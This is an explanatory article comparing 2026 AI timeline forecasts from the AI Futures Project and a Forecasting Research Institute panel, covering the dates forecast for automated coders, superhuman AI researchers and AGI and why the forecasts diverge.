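The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, now expects automated research very soon. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful for programming that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it.

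*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes a new method that the group began using in August. They estimate how many times as fast engineers work with AI, subtract one, and project how quickly the remainder doubles. If engineers are 1.5 times as fast with AI, the remainder is 0.5. After one doubling they would be twice as fast, and after two doublings three times as fast. The method avoids guessing which time horizon an Automated Coder would need, but it depends on reliable estimates of how much AI helps, which are hard to get.

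By 10 November, all the group's forecasters thought a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. A company with such a system would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given such a system only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

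The group changed its forecast because of METR's findings at Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone now makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors. Mowshowitz broadly agrees with the change but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

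The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the panel's experts expect a much longer wait for artificial general intelligence (AGI).

| What has to exist | When forecasters answered | Central forecast |
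|---|---|---|
| An AI that a company would rather keep than its software engineers | April 2026 | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| An AI that a company would rather have than the best human researchers | November 2026 | 2027 (AI Futures Project) |
| AGI, by the panel's definition | April and May 2026 | 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it arrives before 2100 |

The panel's definition of AGI requires a commercially available system to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of a person. The forecast also requires most of the panel to agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Counting the 20% chance that it doesn't, the probability reaches 50% sometime between 2050 and 2065.

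The different definitions explain only part of the gap. Automated AI researchers might lack many of the skills the panel requires of AGI, but if they caused an intelligence explosion in 2027, AI would probably gain those skills long before 2050. Someone who accepted both central forecasts would have to believe that automated research would not cause an explosion, or that its gains would take decades to spread.

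The panel recently underestimated progress on coding. In late 2025, its median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would reach 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

In spring 2026, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030. In May, Claude Mythos Preview could already complete tasks of about three hours at that success rate. If the task length kept doubling every four months, it would reach eight hours in about October 2026. Underestimates like this are only a modest reason to expect AGI earlier than the panel does, because the definition of AGI covers many jobs in which a computer can't check the work.

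Survey forecasts can also change a lot within a year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI researchers' median date for human-level AI moved from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 in 2023, and that rewording the questions can substantially change the answers.

Neither the panel nor the AI Futures Project asked people to choose among the three positions. The panel's survey in late 2025 was meant to provide evidence about an intelligence explosion, but it asked about indirect signs such as coding scores, hiring, company valuations and data centres. Someone could predict rapid growth in all of these and still think a chip shortage would prevent an explosion.

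A pilot survey that METR (2025) ran with the Forecasting Research Institute came closer. It asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters to estimate the chance that AI progress would more than triple in speed if AI matched top human researchers on AI research tasks by 2027. This separates the effect of automated research from when it will arrive. But a low estimate wouldn't distinguish people who expect outside limits from those who expect diminishing returns.
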